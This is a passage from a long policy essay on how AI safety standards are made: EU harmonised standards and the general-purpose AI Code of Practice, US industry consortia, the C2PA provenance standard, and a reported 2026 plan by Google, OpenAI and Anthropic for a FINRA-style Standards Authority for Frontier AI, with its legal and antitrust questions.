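The Commission interprets the ruling narrowly. It says a standard becomes part of EU law only when the Official Journal cites it, so the public has no right to drafts, minutes or members' names. On that interpretation, people have been able to request EN 18286 since October, but they could not use the ruling to see it while they could still influence the text. The European Ombudsman's *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability* (2026) points out that the Court took no position on minutes and lists of participants.

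The Observatory complained to the Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, in July 2025. It wanted the Commission to apply the rules for its own expert groups, which require members to declare conflicts of interest. The Commission replied that these rules would exclude every company that sells AI systems. On 25 November 2026 Anjinho found no maladministration, because the Commission reviews the substance of each standard and had taken steps to hold the standards bodies to account. She also encouraged the Commission to press them for more transparent procedures.

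### The Commission's power to write its own rules

Article 41 of the EU AI Act lets the Commission adopt "common specifications" if standards bodies fail to deliver adequate standards. A company following these specifications would get the same presumption of compliance as one following the standards. The provision gives an industry body a reason to do its work properly, as the nuclear regulator's power to close a plant does.

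The threat has had limited force so far. Although every standard was late, the Commission said in February 2026 that it was not planning common specifications, but would reconsider if it found the finished standards inadequate. It can at least assess the standards itself. In February 2025 about a dozen officials reviewed all the drafts and found problems with their scope and level of detail. For earlier laws the Commission had relied on outside consultants. One of them, EY, has representatives in JTC 21 and works for several companies in the industry. The Commission confirmed that EY would not assess the AI standards.

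Academics at the University of Birmingham want a stronger public role in standard-setting. Their "twin track" proposal, described in *European technical standard-setting process open to influence by industry players, experts warn*, would have the European Commission preside over drafting standards for digital laws, while the existing bodies would keep work such as making products compatible.

### The Code of Practice for general-purpose AI

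JTC 21's standards do not cover the general-purpose models that companies such as OpenAI and Google build. The Act provides a voluntary Code of Practice for these models. Developers that sign it have a recognised way to show that they meet their duties, while others must do so by other means.

Almost 1,000 organisations and individuals expressed interest in drafting the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which began in autumn 2024. Independent chairs and vice-chairs, including the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, wrote the text. Developers had workshops with them that other participants could not attend. The campaign groups Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl said this gave "Big Tech" structural advantages from early on, according to Agence Europe's *Two NGOs denounce intensive lobbying by digital giants*. The press-freedom group Reporters Without Borders left the process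 in protest. The third draft, in March 2025, moved large-scale discrimination from the risks that developers must assess to those they might consider.

Meta also objected to the Code and refused to sign the final version of July 2025, saying it went beyond the Act. The US government had opposed an earlier draft. More than 40 European business leaders asked for a two-year pause in the Act itself. Most of the large American developers signed the Code, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft, while xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

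Either side might complain about any text, so complaints from both don't show that the Code is fair. Its contents are more informative. Signatories whose models pose "systemic risk" must bring in independent external evaluators unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or no qualified evaluator is available. They also promise not to retaliate, legally or technically, against evaluators who publish their findings, if the evaluators meet conditions such as respecting user data and the company's disclosure policy. The W3C's members had refused to make such a promise for browser DRM. The Code protects only chosen evaluators, not every researcher, but it covers account closures as well as lawsuits.

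In February 2026 the Ombudsman opened another inquiry, this time into possible discrepancies between the Code and the Commission's guidelines on the Act. The complainant had also suggested that the Commission adopt the Code through a formal legal act, which would give it general validity across the EU.

### Three American consortia

The Code calls for developers to follow the state of the art in testing, much of which comes from groups they belong to. Three of the best-known groups differ in who controls them.

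| | Frontier Model Forum | US government's AI consortium | MLCommons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members | Six large developers by 2025 | More than 200 companies, universities and non-profits at its launch | More than 100 companies, universities and others |
| Who decides | A board from the member companies | The standards agency NIST | Working groups, by consensus, under a board |
| Who pays | The members | Government, with members supplying expertise, data or tools | Mainly members' fees |
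| What it publishes | Reports on testing and managing risk | Guidance, usually after public comment | Benchmarks, methods and results |
| What binds members | No public safety rules | A research agreement with NIST | Testing rules for those who submit results |

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined in 2024. Only companies that build frontier models can become members, so universities, testers and the businesses that use the models have no vote. SDMI also limited membership to its industry, but it defined that industry much more broadly. The Forum and several philanthropic donors created a fund of more than $10 million for outside safety research. In March 2025 the members announced an agreement to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities. These exchanges are private, which is reasonable,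 but it means outsiders cannot tell whether a member reports everything it should.

NIST launched the US consortium in February 2024 to support the government's new AI Safety Institute. Its members included Intertrust, a DRM company that had received $440 million from Microsoft in a 2004 patent settlement. Intertrust had little power there, since it was one of more than 200 members and NIST itself wrote the guidance.

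That arrangement protected the consortium from control by any one company but left it exposed to a change of government. In March 2025, after Donald Trump returned to office, *Wired* reported that NIST had sent members a revised agreement that no longer listed AI safety, responsible AI or fairness among the skills NIST wanted, and that gave priority to reducing "ideological bias". In June the government renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and made it the industry's main point of contact for testing and voluntary agreements. NIST also began a "zero drafts" project, in which its staff write a first draft with public input and offer it to private standards bodies. This would give a public agency some of the advantage that Microsoft's editor had with ISO/IEC 42001.

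MLCommons, which grew out of a group that compared the speed of AI hardware, released AILuminate in December 2024. AILuminate tests how often a chatbot gives unsafe answers in twelve categories, such as violent crime. MLCommons keeps the official test questions secret so that developers cannot train their models on them, which is a better reason for secrecy than SDMI had for hiding its watermark designs.

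The grading scale gives members more room for influence. A model is graded "good" if it gives between half and one and a half times as many unsafe answers as a reference system, which MLCommons builds from existing models. If the reference models are poor, a mediocre model can still do well. Only the top grade has a fixed threshold, at less than one unsafe answer in a thousand. Some MLCommons members make models that it tests.

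A voluntary benchmark can gain authority when formal standards refer to it. MLCommons says two international standards on AI testing now refer to its benchmarks. European committees can adopt international standards, so a test designed by a consortium could reach a European standard even if its designers never took part in JTC 21.

### C2PA, a standard with certificates

The AI standard most similar to DRM is one for recording where an image, video or audio recording came from. Adobe, Arm, the BBC, Intel, Microsoft and Truepic, which makes image-verification software, founded the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), which develops the standard, in February 2021. Google, Meta, Amazon, OpenAI and Sony later joined its steering committee. The specification is public, and anyone can implement it using free, open-source tools.

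A camera, an editing program or an AI image generator that follows the standard does the following:

1. It calculates a hash of the picture, a short number that changes if anyone alters the file.
2. It writes a set of assertions, which are statements such as the make of the camera, the edits made, or the fact that an AI model produced the picture.
3. It puts the hash of the picture and a hash of each assertion into a short record called the claim.
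4. It signs the claim with a secret key and attaches a certificate, which names the signer and contains a matching public key.

The assertions, claim, signature and certificate together form the manifest, which is usually embedded in the file. For a picture *m* with assertions *a*₁ to *a*ₙ, the claim *c* contains the hashes H(*m*), H(*a*₁), …, H(*a*ₙ), and the signature is Sign(*k*, *c*), where *k* is the secret key. Changing one pixel changes H(*m*), so the picture no longer matches the claim, and nobody without *k* can sign a new claim in the same name. An editing program that follows the standard adds a second manifest that includes the first as an "ingredient", which preserves the picture's history.

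The viewer's software recalculates the hashes and checks the signature with the public key. It then checks whether the certificate's issuer is on the trust list of approved certificate authorities that C2PA maintains. If it is, the software presents the signer as trusted. Otherwise, the software reports that it does not recognise the signer, even if the hashes and signature are valid.

A valid signature shows that a particular signer made the statements and that nobody has altered the file since. The statements may still be false, because a camera that works properly can photograph a fake picture on a screen. A missing manifest also proves little, because many websites remove manifests from uploaded pictures and a forger can delete them.

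### Who can be refused a certificate

C2PA does not encrypt the picture, so anyone can open and copy it, and section 1201's ban on circumvention is hardly relevant. C2PA resembles DRM in its use of a secret key. A company can build a working product from the public specification, but it needs a certificate from an approved authority to appear as trusted on other people's screens.

In 2025 C2PA opened a conformance programme that determines who gets a certificate. An applicant signs a legal agreement and documents how its product meets the specification and protects the signing key. Approved authorities then issue certificates for products that pass. The programme has two assurance levels, and the higher one requires stronger, hardware-backed protection. C2PA froze its earlier, looser interim list at the start of 2026.

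If an open-source program signs pictures on the user's own computer, the user can find the key and sign anything with it, just as people found AACS keys in the memory of software players. The developer can keep the key on a server instead, but then he has to pay for the server, and users depend on it for signatures. A large company can afford this much more easily than a volunteer can. Neal Krawetz, who runs a photo-analysis site, has argued for years that the system also trusts signers too readily, since nothing forces an approved company to tell the truth.

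The admission rules still have a better justification than most DRM terms, because the label would mean nothing if anyone could get a trusted certificate. In September 2025 a photographer found a way to make a Nikon camera put its authenticity signature on a picture it had not taken. Nikon suspended its authentication service and revoked its certificates, including those of customers who had done nothing wrong. AACS had inconvenienced its customers in the same way.

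A refused applicant also loses less than a company refused a DVD key, because its pictures still open everywhere. That could change if newspapers, courts or social networks began to treat unrecognised signers as suspect. A California law signed in October 2025 requires large platforms, from 2027, to detect provenance data that follows widely adopted specifications from an established standards body. The law does not name C2PA, whose specification is the leading one of this kind. The European Commission began work in November 2025 on a separate code of practice for marking AI-generated content, according to ETUC's December 2025 newsletter. Public rules like these could make a private trust list much harder to avoid. The broadcasters' signing system for ATSC 3.0 already goes further, since approved receivers may block a station without a recognised certificate.

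Privacy critics worry about what the manifest discloses. It can record the time, place and device, which might expose a photographer who documents police violence. It may also contain a small copy of the unedited picture, so someone cropped out could remain visible in the file. If a camera signs every picture with the same certificate, anyone can link those pictures. The World Privacy Forum raised concerns like these in a 2024 report, and the human-rights group WITNESS worked inside C2PA to prevent such harms.

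The designers have addressed some of this. The specification does not require a person's name, and it lets an editor remove certain assertions. Google's Pixel 10 phone uses a different certificate for each picture, so that two pictures cannot be linked through their signatures. But these protections depend on each manufacturer's choices, and a user who buys a product with weaker protections may not know it.

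### How companies influence the rules

Counting committee seats doesn't measure influence that happens before a committee meets. For *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), Kevin Wei and three colleagues interviewed 17 experts on American AI policy. They asked what capture would look like, which companies were seeking influence, and how. The experts mainly feared no regulation, weak regulation, or regulation that put some goals too far ahead of others.

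| Channel of influence | Experts who mentioned it, out of 17 |
|---|---|
| Setting the agenda | 15 |
| Advocacy, including lobbying | 13 |
| Influence over academic research | 10 |
| Managing what information policymakers receive | 9 |
| The status and prestige of industry figures | 7 |
| Influence over the media | 7 |

These numbers count the experts who raised each channel and do not measure how well it works. The sample is small, the experts chose what to emphasise, and the study covered American policy in general rather than standards committees. Still, it suggests that a voting limit would address only a small part of the problem.

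Kris Shrishak of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, a longtime participant in standards work, told Corporate Europe Observatory that drafting often starts with an empty page and a call for contributions. Companies that already have an internal policy submit it, and a standard close to that policy costs them little to follow. ISO/IEC 42001 and the proposal for browser DRM at the W3C both had this advantage. Gardhouse and colleagues expect the same with AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision, because developers have much discretion over how to apply the rules.

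### The case for company experts

The people who build frontier models usually know the most about how those models fail. Much of that knowledge is unpublished, and some of it is too dangerous to publish. The Commission defends companies' central role in JTC 21 partly on these grounds, saying that turning legal duties into technical specifications takes "highly technical profiles and industry expertise" and that companies are the main users of the standards. A rule written without companies might require a test that does not work or that measures something that has little to do with safety.

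Formal bodies are also slow. JTC 21 had one harmonised standard in force after more than five years. A consortium of six developers can agree on a testing method in months and revise it when a new model makes it obsolete.

But some of the committee's delay came from a dispute over a text that companies wanted, so the delay is not a clear argument for giving companies control. Independent chairs wrote the Code of Practice in only about ten months, although their task was easier in some ways because the code is voluntary and needed no agreement among national bodies.

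## 2026: the plan for a Standards Authority for Frontier AI

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic belong to the Frontier Model Forum, which has no public safety rules for its members. In 2026 they began planning a body, tentatively called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA), that would write such rules. They first wanted the federal government to oversee it. When the White House could not settle on a plan, they decided to go ahead alone.

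### From a federal watchdog to a private one

The companies modelled their plan on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that writes and enforces rules for American stockbrokers under the supervision of a government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). In *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI*, Thomas (2026) recalls proposing a similar body for AI in April.

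In June the labs gained a reason to want more predictable regulation. After Anthropic released its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models, the Commerce Department imposed export controls that led Anthropic to disable both temporarily. OpenAI made significant changes at the government's request before releasing its Sol model. Both companies called these demands excessive for the safety problems officials had found, according to *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026), a Bloomberg report reprinted in Claims Journal. Officials later lifted the restrictions after informal negotiations. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each published a framework for federal regulation in June, and Google's adopted the FINRA structure.

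On 14 July, Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, proposed a federally supervised standards body in a personal essay, *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*. Its board would include independent experts and open-source representatives, and industry would provide most of its money. At first, developers would volunteer to share their most capable models for testing up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved reliable, a model would have to pass them before anyone could deploy it in the United States. Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026) highlighted the body's proposed power to coordinate an industry-wide slowdown if the dangers grew.

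Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk and Microsoft's Satya Nadella praised the proposal. Three days after the essay appeared, Bloomberg reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a similar plan for a regulator that would report to the SEC. The White House chief of staff was reviewing the plan, which President Trump had not yet seen.

At the same time, Chris Fall resigned after three months as director of CAISI, the government's testing body, leaving it without a permanent head (Stanciuc, 2026, *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months*).

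The White House drafted an executive order to create the new regulator, but the order stalled. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) attributes this to a lack of support inside the administration. *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* (李), a Chinese summary of reporting by The Information and the fullest account of the companies' plan, puts more weight on public opposition from Meta's Mark Zuckerberg and Nvidia's Jensen Huang. Both explanations could be true, since the executives' opposition may well have reduced support among officials. The White House then told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to agree on standards among themselves before the government did anything more.

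On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on AI companies to coordinate on testing and auditing. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had already begun discussing a standards body by then, according to The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body*. OpenAI confirmed the joint work on 15 September, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). News followed on 24 September that the three companies hoped to launch the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA) by early 2027 without government oversight.

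By early December 2026, the companies had not announced a launch or published a charter. Most of what the public knows about SAFA's design comes from unnamed people who spoke to The Information in September, and the companies may have changed the design since.

### What the authority would do

The working group has discussed four main tasks:

- **Testing before release.** SAFA would support outside testers who examine a model before its developer deploys it.
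- **Incident reports.** It would set rules for how developers report safety and security failures.
- **Auditors.** It would decide what qualifications an independent auditor needs.
- **Existing promises.** Developers have made many voluntary safety commitments, and SAFA would specify how to carry them out.

These tasks address real gaps, including the lack of a common reporting process. Voluntary commitments are also hard to check when each company interprets its own, and a common interpretation would at least let outsiders compare them. But companies would then have a say in how much their own promises require.

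The working group has not decided whether SAFA should test models itself. CAISI already does some testing, but some members doubt that it has the resources to keep up and want SAFA to run additional tests. Nobody has settled how the two would divide the work or whose result would count if they disagreed.

The group has also discussed who might lead SAFA. The names include Sriram Krishnan, who advised the Trump administration on AI, Arati Prabhakar, who directed the White House science office under President Biden, the former Secretary of State Condoleezza Rice and the investor David Friedberg. Possible scientific advisers include Beth Barnes, who founded METR, and Paul Christiano, who advises CAISI and sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation. 李 reports that the group had not yet approached some of these people.

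Having leaders from both political parties might protect SAFA from a change of government like the one that quickly altered the priorities of the US government's AI consortium in 2025. It would not alone make SAFA independent of the companies. Christiano's expertise would be valuable, but his seat at the OpenAI Foundation shows why SAFA would need a published rule on financial and professional ties.

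### How FINRA works

FINRA has power because most American brokers must belong to it to do business, so they cannot leave and keep trading if they dislike its rules.

FINRA drafts rules for its members, but a rule generally takes effect only after the SEC approves it. The SEC can also change or delete FINRA's rules and enforce the law against brokers directly. FINRA's staff inspect brokers and investigate suspected violations. FINRA can fine or expel a member. A member can appeal a decision to the SEC and then to a federal court.

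FINRA's board has 12 public governors and 10 industry governors. A public governor cannot have a material business relationship with an industry member. Even if all ten industry governors vote together, they need two public governors to reach a majority. The DVD Copy Control Association's board had no equivalent of the public governors.

This arrangement took decades to develop. The Securities Exchange Act of 1934 left stock exchanges to govern themselves, with the SEC in reserve. William O. Douglas, an early SEC chair, compared the agency's role to keeping a loaded shotgun behind the door. According to the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, experience showed that the industry's regulators did not always do what the market needed, and in 1975 Congress gave the SEC much more power to review and change their rules.

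### Testing the likeness

SAFA's planners have cited FINRA as their model, but the plan they reportedly adopted in September lacks most of what makes FINRA effective.

| | FINRA | Hassabis's proposal, July | SAFA as reported in September |
|---|---|---|---|
| Membership | In practice compulsory for most brokers | Voluntary at first, with tests later compulsory for US release | Undecided |
| Government supervisor | The SEC | A federal role, with the agency not named | None |
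| Force of the rules | Legally binding | Legally binding in the second stage | Voluntary |
| Sanctions | Fines, expulsion | No US release for a model that fails, in the second stage | Not set out |
| Appeals | To the SEC, then a federal court | Not specified | Not set out |
| Board | 12 public and 10 industry governors | Includes independent experts and open-source representatives | Not public |
| Money | From industry | Mostly from industry | Not public |

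Thomas identifies compulsory membership, industry funding and a supervising agency as the main features of such an organisation. SAFA will probably have industry funding, but it would start without a supervising agency. An earlier Lawfare article observed that the Frontier Model Forum, unlike FINRA, lacks legal authority, compulsory membership and government oversight. As reported, SAFA would also lack these, although it would have more to do than the Forum.

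SAFA would have no supervisor, which could make its rules harder to enforce. Thomas expects members of a supervised body to want strict inspection of their rivals, because each rule burdens some developers more than others. He would also let the supervisor write a rule itself if the body missed a deadline for producing an adequate one. At SAFA, a developer that resented an inspection could leave, and no agency would have a rule ready if the members agreed to do very little. American nuclear operators also relied on an industry inspector, but their regulator could close a plant.

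Other pressures might partly replace a supervisor. Governments could buy AI only from companies that follow the standards, or large customers could insist on the same. Thomas suggests the government purchasing rule as an interim step, once CAISI has approved the standards.

Hassabis's two-stage plan is risky if the first stage begins without a supervisor, because developers would write the rules privately and Congress might later make them compulsory. Thomas expects the companies that take part early to shape norms that persist after formal recognition. DVD protection developed in this order, and section 1201 gave the licence legal force although Congress had not reviewed its terms one by one.

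### Can a private body regulate AI under the Constitution?

A stronger SAFA would face legal objections that a voluntary one would not. Under American law, Congress cannot give a private organisation unsupervised coercive power over an industry. Courts have allowed private bodies to help with regulation as long as public officials keep the final say.

Kevin Frazier of the University of Texas School of Law examines this problem in a paper whose abstract appears in Legal Theory Blog's *Frazier on Whether a FINRA for AI Survives Constitutional Scrutiny* (2026). He thinks the case for relying on private experts is serious because the government has limited AI expertise and makes rules slowly. But he calls the case incomplete because this kind of self-regulation has a history of recurring failures and constitutional barriers that its supporters may not fully acknowledge.

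The Cato Institute's article illustrates the barriers with *Alpine Securities Corp. v. FINRA*, in which a broker challenged FINRA's attempt to expel it through a fast-track procedure. A federal appeals court decided at an early stage that FINRA probably could not expel the broker before the SEC had reviewed the merits. Expulsion can put a broker out of business, so the court wanted a public agency to review it first. An AI regulator that could block a model's release would have comparable power over a developer, and might need the same check.

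That check would slow the regulator, because public review, hearings and appeals take time. They protect the companies it governs, but the main argument for private regulation is speed. The article concludes that a single powerful body would gradually turn into a federal agency, as happened to much of FINRA's role after 1975. It proposes letting private organisations write and run tests while the government decides whether to suspend or exclude a developer.

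The Washington Legal Foundation (2026) goes further and argues that FINRA itself is unconstitutional because it enforces federal law without properly appointed officers and denies firms the full protections of the Bill of Rights. On this view, better design could not fix an AI version of FINRA. Courts have not gone that far, and FINRA continues to operate.

The Washington Examiner's *Trump’s FINRA for AI sounds odd* (2026) argues that an AI version of FINRA may be the right fit, though it looks like an odd one, because frontier AI moves much faster than federal rulemaking. The same newspaper had published a case for abolishing FINRA a year earlier.

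Thomas also makes a political argument for a private board. The Supreme Court's decision in *Trump v. Slaughter* lets a president dismiss the heads of independent agencies at will, so any agency supervising AI would be open to political pressure. A private board would be harder to control, as long as only the board could remove its members. Thomas would let industry governors and independent governors each veto new independent candidates, so that both sides respect the people chosen. But companies could also use this veto to keep out someone they expected to be strict.

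Commentators also disagree about which agency should supervise the authority. Fortune (2026) reported that only the SEC has explicit legal authority to delegate power to such organisations. But Congress has also used supervised private bodies for electricity reliability, under the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, and for horse racing. Thomas thinks the SEC lacks the technical knowledge to judge cyber or biological risks and favours building the supervisor around CAISI.

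Most of this argument would not apply to SAFA as reported, because publishing voluntary tests is not an exercise of government power. The tradeoff is that SAFA could not compel anyone to comply.

### Meta, open models and the threshold

SAFA would set the benchmarks used to decide which models count as "frontier" and therefore need assessment. Its planners do not expect the first round to include Meta or many developers of open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. SAFA could include them later if their models reached the threshold.

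This may be welcome to Meta, which objected to both the EU's Code of Practice and the proposed American regulator, because it would have no obligations to SAFA. But Meta might also have no part in writing standards that could later apply to it, and customers might begin to ask why its models lacked SAFA's approval. According to 李, some people in the industry worry that SAFA will become a barrier to entry and that open-weight developers will struggle to take part.

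The founders would have an interest in where the threshold falls. A low threshold could burden smaller rivals with procedures that a large company can easily afford, while a high one could exempt models that are dangerous but not quite the most capable. Thomas would therefore give the decision to the government supervisor, with the industry body only advising. The Cato article would give it to CAISI.

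As a starting point, Thomas suggests covering any developer with a model trained using at least 10²⁶ calculations. A cluster of 10,000 chips, each performing 10¹⁵ calculations a second, would take nearly four months to reach that threshold. Only a company with a very large budget could do that, and Thomas argues that taking part in regulation would cost little in comparison.

The number is easy to check but measures how much computing went into a model rather than what the model can do. Hassabis prefers capability benchmarks, which are a better guide to danger. They would also apply to a small company that built a highly capable model cheaply, perhaps by improving someone else's published model. That company would face the same tests as Google with a smaller budget. Hassabis would exempt all models below his threshold, including those from start-ups and universities, and says any organisation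 could qualify as a frontier lab by building a good enough model. Under his plan, open-source representatives would sit on the board from the start. The September reports do not mention such seats at SAFA.

Thomas would require foreign developers' models to meet American rules but give those developers no vote, partly because the tests could involve secret information about weapons and hacking. Denying them a vote is reasonable for a security test, but it would weaken any claim that the standard was international.

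### Who should pay and who should test

Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy support the idea of a FINRA-style body in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* (Council on Foreign Relations), but they think its success depends on details its sponsors have left open. Nguyen was the chief AI officer of the National Security Agency, and Tabassi the chief AI adviser at NIST.

The three experts compare companies paying their own evaluators to bond issuers paying the agencies that rated their bonds before the 2008 financial crisis. Those ratings lost public trust. FINRA's majority of public governors is meant as a safeguard, but the experts note a concern that changing conflicts of interest can still pull those governors away from the public's priorities.

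The plan separates three jobs. Only funders outside the AI industry would pay for defining what "safe" and "tested" mean. AI companies would pay for shared testing equipment, perhaps through MLCommons. Other institutions would run the tests, for example the research organisation RAND for national security and the Center for Democracy & Technology for civil rights.

This would stop the companies from buying influence over the definition of safety, but Nguyen and colleagues do not say who would supply the outside money. The testers would also depend on the companies for access to models, which the companies now grant one release at a time under non-disclosure agreements. The three experts therefore want contracts that commit a company to several years of both funding and access, including access to models it uses only internally, so that it could not withdraw either after a bad result. SAFA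 could write such a contract, but its founders would have to accept it voluntarily.

Thomas would spread the cost differently, by charging companies that sell computing power, which would pass the charge on to their customers. This would reduce any one developer's influence over the budget, but Google would keep some because it is both a developer and a major seller of computing power.

The Cato article proposes several specialised evaluators instead of one. An evaluator for cyber risks might report to the federal cybersecurity agency, and one for biological risks might report to the health department. Competition could improve their methods and would prevent one body's mistakes from affecting every test. Competition could also lead developers to look for the most lenient evaluator whose approval would still impress customers, as Lerner and Tirole's model would predict. The article acknowledges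 this danger and proposes a minimum federal standard for all evaluators.

Nobody yet knows how to measure these risks very well. Models change between tests, and benchmarks stop being informative once most models do well on them. Nguyen and colleagues propose that the new body certify a company's procedures and continuing monitoring rather than the safety of one version of a model. They would also state openly that early results are provisional. This approach is sensible, although a company could have excellent procedures on paper and still release a dangerous model.

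### The argument over self-regulation

The labs' case for SAFA is that the work is urgent and the government has not acted. A common set of tests and reporting rules could reduce the chance of another break-in like the one at Hugging Face, and the companies can agree on one sooner than Congress can pass a law. Hassabis also argues that competition between companies and countries makes it hard for any of them to slow down alone.

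Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, is among the critics. In *Why AI safety requires more than industry self-regulation*, he argues that companies' own efforts are not enough to make them decide in the public interest. In an earlier article for Brookings, Wheeler and a co-author called for enforceable standards that apply to everyone, because without them some companies could cut corners and leave the public to bear the consequences. This argument is strongest against a voluntary body that some major developers do not join.

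Beier and MacCarthy (2026), in *Congress must pass a new federal law on AI governance*, want legislation that gives civil society a role and the people AI affects a voice. They would not consider a seat on a standards body enough. Bill Gates has also said that self-regulation is insufficient for AI, and Stan counts Nick Clegg, a former Meta executive, among the recent critics.

One person who had worked on the Frontier Model Forum offered the more cynical explanation that companies and policymakers sometimes create an institution to answer public worry about a risk, whether or not it can do much about the risk. SAFA's tasks are specific enough that outsiders could eventually judge whether this is true of SAFA, for example by checking whether any developer had delayed a release because of a SAFA test.

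### The antitrust suit and a possible waiver

On 18 September chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies' leaders had formed an illegal agreement among competitors when they publicly supported slowing AI development, as the Associated Press reported in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026). A public statement of support does not by itself prove an agreement.

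The suit still matters for SAFA because a body that coordinated a slowdown, as Hassabis proposed, would turn companies' separate opinions into joint action. If companies agree to hold back a product, customers may have fewer choices and pay more. A test that leads one developer to delay an unsafe model is easier to defend than an agreement among all developers to release less.

Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver so that companies could discuss safety. Altman said safety work did not need to wait for one. In November the US Chamber of Commerce published *AI & Antitrust* (2026), in which most of the experts who answered its question opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators.

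A waiver would remove some legal risk from useful discussions, including ones about which capabilities should delay a release. But it could prevent a lawsuit by a developer that SAFA had unfairly shut out. In Hydrolevel and Allied Tube, such lawsuits exposed abuse that the standards bodies' own procedures had missed. Guidance from regulators would carry less of this danger because it need not take away anyone's right to sue.

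SAFA could also register under the 2004 law on standards bodies, which would protect it, but not the participating companies, from triple damages. The protection covers only bodies with open, balanced procedures and a right of appeal, so SAFA would have a legal incentive to admit more outsiders. Thomas suggests a route with more government control, in which the president would use the Defense Production Act to sponsor a voluntary agreement exempt from antitrust liability. CAISI would have to approve the resulting guidelines.

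### The public rules around it

SAFA's founders would also be subject to state law. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 15 days. It also protects whistleblowers. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) argues that how California implements the law will affect AI governance elsewhere in the United States and abroad.

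New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It requires developers with annual revenue above $500 million to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation (The Paypers, *New York RAISE Act*, 2026). A similar Illinois law also takes effect at the start of 2027. It is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028 (Morrison Foerster, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, 2026).

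These laws could give SAFA's work more weight than its voluntary status suggests. A developer subject to all three will want one reporting process that satisfies every state, and SAFA could design it. Someone will also have to judge which auditors are competent to do the Illinois audits. If officials relied on SAFA's list of auditors, the companies under audit would have helped to choose who may audit them. The European Commission avoided a similar problem with ISO/IEC 42001 by reading the standard and rejecting it. Illinois could avoid the problem by having public officials decide which auditors are competent.

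Amodei has since called for public powers that SAFA would not have. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes compulsory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators who work inside the labs and a government power to block risky training. It also suggests that developers wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one, although Amodei opposes a general pause. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture" (Axios, *AI leaders beg*, 2026).

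Sacks's charge fits a kind of regulatory capture in which established companies seek rules that newcomers cannot afford to follow. Some of Amodei's proposals could have that effect if they applied to small developers. But a government power to stop training would fall most heavily on the companies that train the largest models, including his own. The charge is hard to judge without knowing the threshold at which the rules would apply and the cost of compliance.

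On 22 September, 21 countries and the EU called for oversight of frontier AI, and the next day Altman asked the UN Security Council for national and international standards. On 9 November six countries, including France and Canada, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security with ten companies, among them OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. According to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026), the call promises outside testing "where appropriate" and shared warnings about serious incidents. It sets no deadlines or common limits on risk. Meta, the United States and China did not sign. Neither did Google, so SAFA's three founders do not all have the same public commitments.

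### Openness, research and users

It is not yet clear whether the public will be able to read SAFA's standards, comment on drafts or see how members voted. Even if the standards are published, a developer might not be able to show that it met them. Hassabis wants the standards body to develop tests whose questions the labs never see, as MLCommons already does. A developer would then need the body's cooperation to get a result, much as a manufacturer needs a licensing body's keys to make a DVD player. A fair system would let any developer request a test at a price it could afford and appeal the result.

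SAFA could help outside research a good deal, since a tester with its backing might get earlier and deeper access than a member of the public with a chat account. The reports do not indicate whether testers could publish unfavourable findings without the developer's consent, or whether companies would promise not to sue testers or close their accounts. The EU's Code of Practice already contains such a promise for evaluators who meet its conditions. The qualification system could also hurt researchers if companies used it as a reason to refuse access to anyone without a certificate. After OpenAI's dismissals in October, SAFA would need to specify what a developer's employees may tell an evaluator.

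The reported plan does not directly restrict users as a DVD's region code does. The main risk to them would come later, if a government made approval compulsory and extended it to models that people download and run themselves. Thomas would allow companies to deploy a foreign open-weight model in the United States only if it were on a public register. The deployer would also have to declare, under penalty, that it had not modified the model to weaken its safeguards or increase its dangerous capabilities. This requirement resembles the robustness rules that stopped people from altering DVD players, but it has a stronger justification, because a modified model could help someone attack other people. But a researcher might need to remove a safeguard to study it, so such a rule would need an exception that did not depend on the developer's permission.

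Users also have interests that safety tests may not cover. Nguyen and colleagues warn that the public will not trust a body that examines only what companies and security agencies fear and ignores privacy, jobs and inequality. They propose reserving seats for public-interest organisations and protecting funding for tests related to people's rights. SAFA's reported tasks concern safety and security, and its planners have not announced any seats for users.
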